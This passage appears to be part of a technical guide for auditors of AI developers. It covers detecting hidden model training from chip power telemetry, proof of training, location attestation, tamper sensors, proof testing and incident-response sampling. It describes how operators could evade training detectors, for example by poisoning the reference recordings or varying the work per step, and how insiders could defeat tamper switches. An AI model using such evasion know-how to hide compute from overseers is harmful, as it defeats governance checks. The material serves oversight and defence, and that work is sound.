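An auditor without meter readings shouldn't substitute the equipment's rated power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which a server rated at 10.2 kilowatts peaked at 8.4 kilowatts under AI workloads. An auditor who assumed that a fully busy server draws its rated power would wrongly conclude that this one was idle almost a fifth of the time, even at its peak.

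### Telling training from other work

Power readings are more useful for identifying what kind of work a chip did. During training, chips repeat a cycle of processing data, calculating how to improve the model and updating its weights. Inference, which means running a finished model, has no update step.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the idea of inspecting training through its hardware. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, companies would keep records proving which training run had produced each snapshot, and authorities would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Baker and colleagues later divided the problem into checking declared work and ruling out undeclared work. In 2025 they judged that the technical methods could probably still be circumvented. Experiments published in 2026 give a better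 idea of how well some of these methods work.

| Study | Measurement | Main result | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Telemetry once a second, on nine chip models | 98.2 percent accuracy; 3.06 percent of other work wrongly flagged as training | 43–87 percent of disguised training detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one chip's power cables | 97 percent accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88 percent detected, or at least 98 percent with an added rule |
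| Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | Current probe on one chip, compared with recordings of declared work | At least 99.9 percent of five-second samples of hidden training flagged | Missed all hidden training when the reference recordings were wrong |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulated power meter for a whole data centre | At least 96 percent of undisguised training detected, with 1 percent false alarms | Up to 73 percent of five-minute samples missed |

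Even a small error rate produces many errors in a large cluster. If 4 million of the example's job hours were inference, a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent would label about 122,000 of them as training, which is more than half the size of the unexplained remainder. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of it idle. On 10,000 chips, that rate would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour. A single alarm is a weak basis for estimating the rate, but an auditor couldn't investigate that many alarms by hand.

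In the hardest telemetry cases, the evaders knew how the classifier worked and used a trick it had not been trained on. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. When Rahman and Tajdari spread disguised training over several chips, they detected at least 99.6 percent of it, partly because of its communication patterns. This is encouraging, since nobody trains a leading model on a single chip.

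Kimpson's method probably fits an audit best. The other classifiers are designed to detect training, but an employee who secretly runs a model for paying customers is doing inference. Kimpson's monitor learns the company's declared work and flags anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, usually within three seconds.

The monitor can miss training if the recording it learns from already contains some. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed the best-hidden training run completely and raised no false alarm that might have revealed the fault. It still flagged openly run training, so a simple test would not have revealed the fault either. The auditor therefore has to supervise the recording herself and later test the monitor with work that closely resembles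 what the company declared. All of this evidence comes from one chip and a very small model.

The method in the data-centre study is closer to what an auditor could install, since one meter would cover a whole site. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, so hourly readings would not work. An operator who varied the amount of work in each training step could hide most five-minute samples, but the method still caught 87 percent of such runs within a day. In small training experiments, varying the work this way required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

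However, the training run in that simulation used 90 percent of the AI chips' peak power. The simulated data centre also contained four small training runs, each using about 1 percent, which counted as normal background. A hidden job on 278 of 10,000 chips would be much more like one of these small runs. The method also recognises training only by its regular rhythm, and some kinds of inference have a similar rhythm.

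*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that training and inference may become harder to distinguish as they converge technically. Baker and colleagues already consider the distinction too coarse for most rules, partly because companies use inference to generate training data.

### Proving that the declared work happened

A company could also pad its records by listing a 100-hour job as 130 hours and using the other 30 for something else. Proof of training is meant to expose this. The company saves the model at regular intervals, along with the data used between saves, and the auditor reruns some of those segments on computers she trusts. If 50 of 1,000 segments are false, a random sample of 45 has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one, and rerunning the sample takes 4.5 percent of the original computing. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed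 to fool such a check is an open problem.

In their paper on power limits, Kimpson and colleagues note that proof-of-training methods depend on the company's cooperation. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference are meant to show that a model ran while keeping its contents secret, but they report that a "hollow" model can pass these proofs with little computation. Even a sound proof shows only that the declared work took place, so the auditor still needs the balance to determine what else the chips could have done.

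Hardware might one day produce the records directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor beside each AI chip that would issue "receipts" showing what data the chip processed and how. The paper doesn't resolve how to stop a company from disguising the results of undeclared computing as training data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the design as being at an early stage, so auditors can't yet ask for such receipts.

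### Checking where the chips are

An auditor can't visit every site each week, but she may be able to check remotely that the chips haven't moved. A server at a known location sends a chip a request for a signed reply, as in attestation, and measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds of the request is at most 200 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers can narrow down the area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends combining such checks with other evidence.

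Avellar and Grunewald report a working prototype on NVIDIA's H100 chips. They put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method doesn't work on a chip in a crate or a warehouse, and an attacker who controls one of the servers can falsify its measurements. The method also depends on the servers' locations being recorded correctly. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test in which one of 169 responding measurement points gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong.

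In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. NVIDIA already offers data centres optional software that reports location, though *5G CATS* (2026) points out that the software leaves enforcement to others. In a company audit, location checks can show that chips have not gone abroad, but they don't replace the count because they can't distinguish two buildings in the same city.

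### Cost and secrecy

Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect probes to need continuous on-site supervision. Probing a random sample would cost less. If 278 of 10,000 chips are doing hidden work, probes on 107 randomly chosen chips have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The company could see the probes and move the hidden work elsewhere, so the auditor would have to move the probes without warning. Built-in telemetry costs almost nothing by comparison and can cover the whole cluster, so it is a sensible first check even though it is vulnerable to forgery.

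Companies also have good reason to worry that audits could expose their secrets. Rahman and Tajdari emphasise that telemetry doesn't include model weights or training data, but a probe that takes many readings per second may reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights. An audit could therefore give attackers a new way to steal the weights it is meant to protect. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the data on secured computers that output little more than a pass or fail. Slower recording might also help, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings per second.

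### Rented capacity and missing chips

The records for a company's own cluster can balance even if the company trains a model secretly on rented chips. Cloud providers keep allocation logs and bills, which are better evidence than the company's own scheduler logs because an outside firm produces them. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a customer can spread its work over several providers so that no single one notices, and they propose that providers share information. An auditor of a single company can more simply search its payments for cloud providers and ask each one how many chip-hours it supplied. The auditor also needs to see the company's investment and partnership agreements, because a provider may supply computing power in exchange for shares, in which case no payment would appear.

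The balance can't reveal chips that the company never entered in its inventory, because it starts from the number of known chips. Baker and colleagues suggest finding hidden data centres through whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies, and note that large ones often have their own electrical substations. A company auditor can't call on intelligence agencies, but she can interview staff and compare the inventory with suppliers' sales records, property leases and electricity contracts. A large secret site would be hard to hide from all of these checks, but a small one might be missed, since 278 chips and their servers need only about 0.3 megawatts and an affiliated firm could have bought them second-hand. The auditor should therefore list the sites and rented capacity that her balance covers, and limit her conclusion to those.

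## Testing safety-critical hardware that seldom has to act

AI chips generate records whenever they run, so an auditor reconciling their hours has plenty to compare. But much of the hardware that protects the chips and the stored weights does nothing visible for years. A tamper switch acts only when someone opens a cabinet, and an emergency cut-off acts only when there is a fire. The auditor has to find out whether each device would still work if needed, and can seldom tell from its log.

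The auditor first needs to know what each device records while it waits to act, who set the acceptable range, and what should happen when a reading falls outside it.

| Equipment | What to log | Who sets the range | What should happen outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-storage module | Temperature, voltage, battery, tamper state | The maker | It stops working or erases its keys |
| Tamper switch on a rack | Open or closed, and faults in the wiring | The company | An alarm goes off unless a work order covers the opening |
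| Accelerator's root of trust | Firmware hashes at each start, rejected firmware | The maker signs the firmware, and the company approves versions | The chip rejects unsigned firmware, and the company withholds keys and weights |
| Cooling and power protection | Air and coolant temperature, coolant flow, humidity, voltage, battery charge | Equipment makers and the company | Backup equipment takes over, or the servers shut down in order |
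| Door interlock | State of both doors, every override | The company, within fire rules | The second door stays locked until the first closes |
| Emergency cut-off | Switch position, faults in the circuit | The company, within electrical and fire rules | Power goes off, and staff can see which switch did it |

A root of trust is the part of a chip that checks the first software to run and signs the chip's attestations. These attestations describe the software as it was at start-up, so a server that has run for eight months without a restart may sign a new one every hour that repeats the same eight-month-old hashes.

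### Heat, cold and voltage in key-storage modules

An attacker may chill a module so that its memory keeps its contents for longer after a power cut, or briefly lower the voltage so that its processor skips a security check. Out-of-range temperature or voltage readings can therefore indicate an attack as well as a fault such as a broken fan.

FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that handles encryption keys. The standard, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), sets four security levels and takes its technical requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. According to atsec (2024), a testing laboratory, a Level 3 module needs either environmental failure protection or environmental failure testing. A Level 4 module must have the protection and defences against deliberately induced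 faults.

A module with failure protection measures its own temperature and voltage, and shuts down or erases its unprotected keys if either leaves the normal range. In failure testing, a laboratory takes a sample module beyond its normal range beforehand and confirms that its secrets stay safe. A module that passed this test may have no sensor. If the server room reached 60°C, a module with protection should have shut down or erased its unprotected keys, but one that had only passed the test might have kept running and logged nothing. The auditor would then need the room's temperature record to find out about the overheating.

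She can find out which kind she has from the module's security policy, a public document that the maker writes. NIST's template for it, *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy*, has a table for the lowest and highest temperature and voltage, with one column for protection or testing and another for the result.

Two such policies show how differently modules can react. Amazon Web Services' *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024) covers the module behind its key management service. The module meets the Level 3 physical security requirements. IBM (2021) describes the 4769, a card certified to Level 4 of the older standard, FIPS 140-2.

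| Condition | Amazon Web Services module | IBM 4769 |
|---|---|---|
| Too cold | Shuts down below −8°C | Stays in reset below 0°C; destroys its secrets below −38°C |
| Too hot | Shuts down above 54°C | Stays in reset above 83°C; destroys its secrets above 90°C |
| Wrong supply voltage | Shuts down below 10 V or above 14 V | Stays in reset below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V; destroys its secrets above 6.28 V |
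| Someone breaks into the case | Leaves visible damage for staff to find | A sensor mesh triggers destruction of the secrets |

The IBM card recovers from a reset once conditions return to normal, but it never works again after destroying its secrets. It destroys them if someone drills through the case, and also if its battery falls below 2.4 volts. This protects against theft, but a company with no other copy of the keys could lose access to its own weights. IBM recommends checking for low-battery warnings as often as possible and replacing a weak battery promptly. It also suggests investigating the type of any tamper event and comparing the event with other logs.

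Amazon Web Services advises staff to inspect its module for dents, cracks and signs of drilling whenever it reboots unexpectedly or stops responding. An auditor can list the reboots and look for an inspection record for each. Heat or bad voltage can cause a reboot, but so can a person, because anyone who can reach the management interface can switch the module off without authenticating. Authorised operators can also delete the module's audit log files, so the auditor should check that the company copies those files elsewhere before they are deleted.

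The module's routine health checks could miss a faulty temperature sensor. The module returns "healthy" to a basic query if it has been set up and has joined its group of modules. Once a day it tests its encryption, signatures and random numbers, but the listed tests don't include the temperature sensor or the case, so a module whose sensor always reads 25°C could pass them all.

NIST warns that conforming to the standard doesn't ensure that a particular module is secure, and leaves the operator responsible for judging whether the protection is sufficient. The auditor should compare the installed firmware with the certified version, because IBM treats any other firmware as outside the certificate. She should also check whether the certificate is still active. NIST's *Certificate #4079*, for the IBM 4769, is now on the historical list because the older standard has expired, and *Certificate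 #4558*, for a later IBM card, had an end date of September 21, 2026. A card doesn't stop working when its certificate expires, but it is then wrong to describe it as "currently validated." BSI, the British standards body, publishes a standard with checklists for testing modules where they are installed.

### Cooling, power and doors

ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, recommends that the air entering most servers be between 18°C and 27°C, and allows 15°C to 32°C for its A1 class of equipment. The sensor has to be at the server's air intake, because air in the aisle behind the racks is much hotter, and it needs calibration, as a vaccine logger does. In a liquid-cooled cluster, the log should also include coolant temperature and flow, because a blocked pipe can overheat a chip while the room air stays at 22°C.

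The company can set one limit for a warning, say 27°C, and another for shutting down, say 32°C. If the intake air is at 24°C when the cooling fails and warms by 2°C a minute, it passes the first limit after a minute and a half and the second after four minutes. A logger that takes a reading every five minutes might not detect either crossing until the air was already too hot.

NIST's catalogue of security controls covers this equipment mainly in its physical and environmental family. PE-14 requires a company to keep temperature, humidity and similar conditions within levels it chooses and to monitor them as often as it chooses, with an alarm as an optional addition. PE-6 covers monitoring of physical access, PE-11 backup power, PE-13 fire protection and PE-15 water damage. PE-10 requires emergency power switches that authorised staff can reach and others can't easily activate. SI-6, in another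 family, is closer to what an auditor of idle equipment needs, because it requires the company to verify that chosen security functions work and to alert someone when a test fails.

Safety measures can weaken security. Doors that normally stay locked may have to open in a fire so that people can get out, and an emergency cut-off may also switch off the cameras and badge readers. An intruder could set off a fire alarm to unlock the doors. The auditor should ask what each door does when power fails or the fire alarm sounds, and whether the cameras and tamper sensors have their own batteries.

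Thiergart and colleagues want interlocking doors with sensors that detect tailgating at every entrance to the most secure zones. In the earlier badge-reader example, these doors would have stopped the auditor's colleague from following her into the server room. To test them, she can hold the first door open and try the second, then have two people try to enter on one badge. The same draft leaves open how far separate secure zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression. If zones share these systems, one fault or saboteur could disable protection in several zones at once.

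### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

Key-storage modules can keep secrets inside a small protected case, but an AI accelerator has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want tamper protection to extend beyond the root of trust to the computing cores and memory. Under their draft, the chip should detect tampering, and its response "may include" erasing sensitive data. The draft leaves the mechanism to the company's own risk assessment, so an auditor can't use the draft alone to fault a chip that raises an alarm without erasing anything.

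Erasure does less harm on an accelerator than on a key-storage module, because the company can reload the weights from storage. But if each of 10,000 chips raised a false alarm every 20 years, the cluster would have 500 a year, more than one a day, and any of them might interrupt a training run. Staff would be tempted to make the tamper sensors less sensitive, so the auditor should ask for the history of the sensors' settings as well as the alarm records.

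The company should test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. Besides the tests of attestation and unsigned code mentioned earlier, the draft calls for checking that the server's main processor can't read memory the chip has closed off. It also calls for physically inspecting critical hardware in general, before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests.

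The draft gives no sample size, and the right one depends on how many chips the fault affects. If a design flaw affects every chip, testing one can reveal it. Suppose instead that someone has altered 100 chips in a delivery of 10,000, and that the tests always detect an altered chip. By the formula that nuclear inspectors use, a random sample of about 295 chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. If only five were altered, the same sample would have a 14 percent chance, and reaching 95 percent would take about 4,500 chips.

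A chip with a hidden back door could still pass every functional test. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who changes a chip during manufacturing can bypass all its other protections, so they want chipmakers to use anti-tamper measures from design onwards. The draft also leaves open whether accelerators that meet these requirements will be available in time.

Delivery records can help rule out a swap in transit. Thales, which makes key-storage modules, tells customers in *Verifying the Integrity of Your Shipment* to compare the serial numbers on the tamper-evident bags with an advance shipping notice. An auditor should get the notice directly from the supplier.

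### Why a quiet log is weak evidence

Imagine that a rack's tamper switch has a 4.4 percent chance of being broken, and that in any year there is a 5 percent chance of someone opening the rack without permission. The log shows no openings all year. A broken switch would certainly produce that log, and a working one would produce it 95 percent of the time. The chance that the switch is broken, given the quiet log, is

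**0.044 ÷ (0.044 + 0.956 × 0.95) = 4.6 percent**

A year of silence has told the auditor almost nothing, and the little it has told her counts against the switch.

A heartbeat shows only that the electronics work. The switch may have rusted in the closed position, or somebody may have taped a magnet to it. Better alarm circuits have a resistor at the far end of the wire so the panel can distinguish a closed switch from a cut or short-circuited wire, but they would not detect the magnet either.

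Ordinary maintenance provides better evidence without extra testing. If work orders show that engineers opened the rack on six dates, the log should contain six openings. Five would suggest an intermittent fault or a wrong work order, and none would mean that the switch that detects openings had been useless since at least the first visit. If nobody has opened a rack, someone has to test its switch deliberately.

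### Proof testing

Engineers have the same problem with emergency valves in chemical plants, which may sit open for years and then have to close at once. IEC 61508, the international standard on functional safety, deals with it through proof tests. These are periodic tests meant to find faults that would stop the device from acting and that nothing else would reveal, so that staff can repair them. For a single device that has to act no more than about once a year, a common approximation is

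**average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2**

The failure rate includes only those hidden, disabling faults. The device works just after a successful test. The chance that it has since failed grows almost linearly, reaching about the failure rate times the interval just before the next test. The average over the interval is half of that, so the formula divides by two.

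At a failure rate of 10^-5 per hour, or about one failure in 11 years, the results are:

| Time between tests | Average chance that the device won't act | Chance just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| One year (8,760 hours) | 4.4 percent | 8.8 percent |
| Three months (2,190 hours) | 1.1 percent | 2.2 percent |
| One month (730 hours) | 0.37 percent | 0.73 percent |

If a company had 200 such switches, an average of about nine would be broken at any given time with yearly tests, compared with fewer than one with monthly tests.

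The auditor should ask where the failure rate came from. If the company tests all 200 switches after a year and finds 17 broken, its own records give a rate of 17 ÷ (200 × 8,760), or about 10^-5 per hour. Small samples are much less informative. Ten switches that all pass after a year are still compatible with a rate of 3.4 × 10^-5 per hour, which would make the average chance of failure 15 percent under yearly tests.

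The auditor also needs to see what condition each device was in when the tester found it. A technician who cleans and adjusts a switch before testing it may repair a fault that the test was meant to find, and the record will then show a pass for a switch that may have been broken for months.

Some devices can't be tested fully without destroying them. IBM describes a command that sets off its card's tamper response, but using it destroys the card's secrets, makes the card unusable and requires IBM's cooperation. A company loses less by testing cards it is retiring. Staff can open the case, then check that the card no longer gives a valid signed reply. If all ten cards tested pass, up to about a quarter of the remaining cards could still be faulty, at 95 percent confidence. This is modest evidence, but better than a log in which no card has ever had to respond.

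### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, so it underestimates the chance of failure in old equipment that is wearing out. It also assumes that the failure rate times the interval is well below one, that repairs are immediate and complete, and that the test does no damage. It covers one device at a time. Two switches on the same power supply can fail together, so multiplying their separate probabilities would greatly overstate the protection.

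Its weakest assumption is probably that the test finds every hidden fault. A test button may sound the siren without checking the switch, and starting a generator with nothing connected doesn't show that it can carry the servers' load. Suppose monthly tests find 90 percent of faults and the rest remain until the company replaces the device after ten years. The detectable faults add 0.33 percentage points to the average chance of failure, and the others add 4.4. The total, 4.7 percent, is slightly worse than with one complete test a year. A yearly test that opens the real door and follows the alarm to the guard's desk can therefore reduce the chance of failure more than monthly tests with the button. The guard's response time needs a separate test.

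The formula also doesn't cover sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't act at random. An insider can disable a switch the day after its monthly test, or disable all 200 at once, and restore them before the next test. If he needs them disabled for only two hours, even a monthly test at a random time has a 0.3 percent chance of catching him. Testing more often would help very little.

Evidence that lasts until someone looks at it, such as a broken seal, is more useful here. atsec notes that seals on Level 3 and Level 4 modules must have unique identities. An auditor can apply the same idea to racks by recording each seal's number herself. The insider would then have to leave a broken seal, a seal with the wrong number or a forgery good enough to pass her inspection.

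## Testing that out-of-range events were answered

A working sensor and an accurate log show that the company could have known something was wrong. The auditor still has to find out whether anyone acted on it in time. *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), a statement by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a slow response at the British outsourcing company Capita. A malicious file reached an employee's device on March 22, 2023, and a high-priority alert followed within ten minutes. Capita aimed to respond within one hour but took 58 hours to quarantine the device. A week after the download, nearly a terabyte of data left the network, about the size of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples.

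The response time matters more than whether the alarm worked and someone eventually dealt with it. An auditor who checked only those two things would have found nothing wrong. The law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis, *UK's ICO issues a £14 million fine for poor data security*, reports the regulator's view that isolating the device within four hours would probably have limited the attack.

### One event from reading to closed case

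In a hypothetical example, a backup account reads the file that holds a company's model weights at 02:14 on October 6. No approved job matches the read, and the limit for unmatched reads is zero. The auditor should be able to follow the event through eight stages in the response record.

| Stage | Time | What the record should contain | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 02:14 | The reading, the limit and the device | Storage system's raw log |
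| Alert | 02:15 | Severity, and who received it | Messaging service |
| Acknowledgement | 02:21 | Who took the case | Analyst's login records |
| Containment | 02:29 | What the analyst blocked | Account system and key log |
| Investigation | 02:40 to 09:30 | The cause, the evidence examined and how far back the search went | Searches run in the log store |
| Decision on the weights | 10:15 | Whether to treat them as exposed, why, and who decided | Key replacements, boundary counter |
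| Corrective action | October 14 | What staff changed to prevent a repeat | Change records |
| Sign-off | October 16 | Who confirmed that the change works | A repeat of the test |

The company might report a response time of eight minutes, measured from acknowledgement to containment, but the response took 15 minutes from the out-of-range reading. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could have sent out the whole 1-terabyte model in 13 minutes. A cap of 1 megabit per second on outgoing data would have limited the loss to about 110 megabytes before the analyst blocked the account.

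The record also needs a case number that the system assigns automatically, the identifiers of the raw log entries, and a history of edits. For each stage, it should show when the action happened and when someone wrote it down. It is acceptable for an analyst to block an account at 02:29 and write up the action at 07:00, as long as the record shows both times.

The decision on the weights is the hardest stage to judge. A clinic can set exposed vaccines aside until the manufacturer responds, but a company can't set aside a copy of the weights that has already left its systems. It has to decide whether to treat the weights as stolen, replace keys and passwords, search for copies elsewhere and report a breach. As with vaccines, the people who run the storage should not make that decision. If the company concludes that the event was a false alarm, the auditor should look for the evidence, such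 as a boundary counter showing that almost no data left that night.

### Alarm response times for secure rooms

Companies set most of these time limits themselves, but the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets limits for physical alarms. It adopts the response times of ICD 705, the American standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The limit is 5 minutes for open storage, where secret material is accessible outside locked containers, and 15 minutes for closed storage, where it is kept in approved containers whenever the room is empty. A room of running servers is probably open storage, since the model weights are in use day and night.

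An auditor can test this duty by comparing two time stamps, one from the alarm panel and one for the guard's arrival. The guard in the badge-reader example took eight minutes, which met his company's ten-minute rule but would fail the five-minute one.

The underlying specification, *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, is looser for rooms in the United States, where it allows 15 minutes for open storage too if further layers of security protect the area. The SL5 draft calls for these layers, such as fences and controls at the building's entrance, so a company could argue that it has 15 minutes. The auditor should settle in writing which limit applies before she sees any response times.

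Under the specification, every alarm counts as an unauthorised entry until someone resolves it. Guards must arrive quickly and then protect the room until a person with the right clearance comes, normally within 60 minutes, to inspect the inside, look for the cause and reset the system. The company must disable automatic resets, so an alarm that cleared itself after 40 seconds is an audit finding even if nobody had entered.

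The specification also limits false alarms to one per 30 days in each separately controlled part of the system. Over a 92-day quarter that comes to about three per part, few enough for guards to take each one seriously. If there are more, the company has to find the cause, fix it and document the repair.

### Tracing in both directions

Companies usually offer an auditor a list of closed cases. Sampling from that list can't reveal cases missing from it, a problem auditors also face when checking a company's unpaid bills.

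She therefore starts with the raw readings, applies the limits herself and looks for a case matching each out-of-range event. This is harder than starting with the company's alerts, but it can catch events that a faulty or silenced alert rule missed. Inspectors used this method to find the vaccine providers who had logged out-of-range temperatures and recorded no action.

Then she works backwards from each case to the readings that prompted it. This can expose cases that someone wrote up later to fill a gap in the records. A case dated August 9 looks suspicious if its number falls between two cases from late September, or if the analyst named in it was on holiday that day. She should also check that the recorded action took place. If an analyst is recorded as blocking an account at 02:29, the account system should have an entry for the block.

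The number of alerts needn't match the number of cases, because one broken switch can raise 100 alerts that all belong in a single case. But grouping alerts can hide an event. If an analyst attaches a new alert to an old case about the same server, the alert may never be looked at again, so the auditor should read some of the attached alerts and check that they had the same cause as the others in the case.

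### How many cases to examine

Suppose staff mishandle a share p of all cases. The chance that one randomly chosen case is fine is 1 − p, and the chance that n cases are all fine is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to the risk the auditor will accept of seeing no failure, and solving for n, gives

**n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − failure rate)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 95 percent confidence and a failure rate of 5 percent, that is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4, which she rounds up to 59.

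| Failure rate | 90 percent confidence | 95 percent confidence | 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 22 cases | 29 cases | 44 cases |
| 5 percent | 45 cases | 59 cases | 90 cases |
| 1 percent | 230 cases | 299 cases | 459 cases |
| 0.1 percent | 2,302 cases | 2,995 cases | 4,603 cases |

The formula assumes a random sample from a large number of cases. With only 60 cases, three of them bad, a sample of 38 is enough for 95 percent confidence.

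If all 59 cases are fine, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent, which means almost 50 out of 1,000 cases could still be bad. If she finds one failure, the rate could be as high as 7.8 percent, and she can't restore her original conclusion by drawing a sixtieth case to replace it. If a record is missing, then under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, she should consider what she would conclude if that item were wrong, and whether the reason it is missing raises doubts about the honesty of managers or staff.

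The same standard gives examples of failure rates an auditor might tolerate in a financial control: 5 percent or less if she relies heavily on the sample, and 10 percent or more if she has other evidence. Neither rate suits this test, because the company claims that it answered every event, and a sample can refute that claim but can't confirm it.

She also has to decide what counts as a failure. The PCAOB standard treats controls that only work in combination as a single procedure. If acknowledgement, containment and investigation each fail in 2 percent of cases, up to 6 percent of events had a failure at some stage, even though each stage's rate looks acceptable by itself.

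Testing every event with a program is often better than testing a sample. This works when the rule is exact and the data are in fixed fields, as with "someone acknowledged the alert within 15 minutes". Checking 100,000 alerts then takes little more effort than checking 59. A program can't easily tell whether an explanation is true, so the auditor still has to read all the serious cases and a random sample of the others.

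Testing everything can also create false confidence. PCAOB (2024) warns that a poorly designed computer analysis may not provide sufficient evidence. If staff can edit the field that holds the acknowledgement time, a program that reads that field will accept any time they type. Before relying on her program, the auditor should run it on a file in which she has hidden a few known failures.

### A quarter's alerts

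A hypothetical company requires an analyst to acknowledge every alert within 15 minutes and open a case for it. The company reports that staff acknowledged 98 percent of alerts on time from July to September. The auditor applies the company's limits to the raw readings and finds 1,240 out-of-range events.

| What happened | Events |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged on time, with a case opened that day | 1,032 |
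| Acknowledged on time according to a case created in October | 6 |
| Acknowledged late | 21 |
| Alert raised, but no case | 1 |
| Alert suppressed by a rule | 180 |
| Total | 1,240 |

The company divided 1,038 by the 1,059 alerts that had cases, which gives 98.0 percent. It left out the missing case and the events it had suppressed. Dividing 1,032 by all 1,240 events gives 83.2 percent, but that is unfair to the company, because 171 of the suppressed events were scheduled backups that it had approved in advance. Excluding those backups raises the figure to 96.5 percent and leaves 37 events to explain.

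Nine of them are reads of the weight file whose alerts were suppressed. A rule meant to silence alerts during the Sunday backup silenced them for the backup account at all hours. Seven of the reads were repeats of failed backups, and nobody can explain the other two.

The case numbers skip from 4417 to 4419, which reveals the missing case. A nightly copy of the case system still holds number 4418, an alert that outgoing data had passed the 30-day limit of 10 gigabytes. A manager had deleted it as a duplicate of another case, but that case concerned a different server. While nobody was investigating, the total rose to 14 gigabytes. A random sample of 59 events would have had less than a 5 percent chance of including this one.

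Of the 21 late acknowledgements, 18 were for minor alerts on the night shift and took between 16 and 40 minutes. The other three were for chips that had failed attestation, and took between two and nine hours on a night when the only analyst was ill. The company's systems had automatically withheld keys and weights from those chips in the meantime.

The six cases from October have creation dates two days after the auditor asked for the records. For four of them, other logs show that an analyst acted at the stated time. For the other two, the auditor finds no sign that anyone acted.

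### Grading the findings

Some inspection schemes fix the grades in advance. For rooms that store classified American defence material, STIG Viewer's *Vault/Secure Room Storage Standards* (2026) grades a failure to test intrusion alarms periodically as "medium". STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026) grades a failure to meet the standard for the intrusion detection system itself as "high". Fixed grades leave the company less room to bargain, but they don't reflect how long a fault lasted or what else protected the room.

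For AI infrastructure, the auditor will probably have to agree on a severity scale with the company beforehand. In this example, a high finding means someone could have taken the weights unnoticed, or the records are in doubt. A medium finding means a control failed repeatedly or seriously while something else still gave protection. A low finding means the failure had little effect.

| Finding | Grade | Reason |
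|---|---|---|
| Two unexplained reads of the weight file | High | Someone could have copied the weights, and nobody looked |
| Deleted case about outgoing data | High | Data kept leaving after the alert |
| Six cases created in October | High | Other records may be false too |
| Three failed attestations left for hours | Medium | The chips received no keys or weights |
| 18 minor alerts acknowledged late | Medium | Each is trivial, but together they show that the night shift can't keep up |
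| Seven suppressed repeats of backups | Low | Backup records explain them, though nobody had checked |

A harmless outcome shouldn't lower a grade much, because the analyst who ignored the alert didn't know it was harmless. Intent should raise the grade, since under the PCAOB standard fraud ordinarily calls for wider consideration than an error. If a manager had told staff to invent the two unsupported responses, the auditor would have to recheck many of the 1,032 records she had accepted.

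Repeated delays matter as well as single long ones. Clifford Chance's *ICO fines Capita for UK GDPR infringements* (2025) notes that the regulator's finding on alerts covered the seven months from September 2022 to March 2023, not just the 58-hour delay. Capita's security centre had been missing its targets for at least six months before the attack. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO fines Capita £14 million over 2023 data breach*, the centre is understood to have had one analyst per shift. An auditor who reviewed the late acknowledgements in January could have reported the problem two months before the break-in.

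### Why staff miss alerts

Most security alerts have no link to a real attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, cites measurements from one large security centre where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts had such a link. An analyst there would close about 10,000 alerts for each one linked to an attack.

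As with the classifiers that detect training, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless alerts would flag about 100 of them for every real attack. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity or trusting the tool's score. Ndichu and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. They define an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which nobody reached a decision. An auditor can calculate this rate from the case records and should include suppressed alerts.

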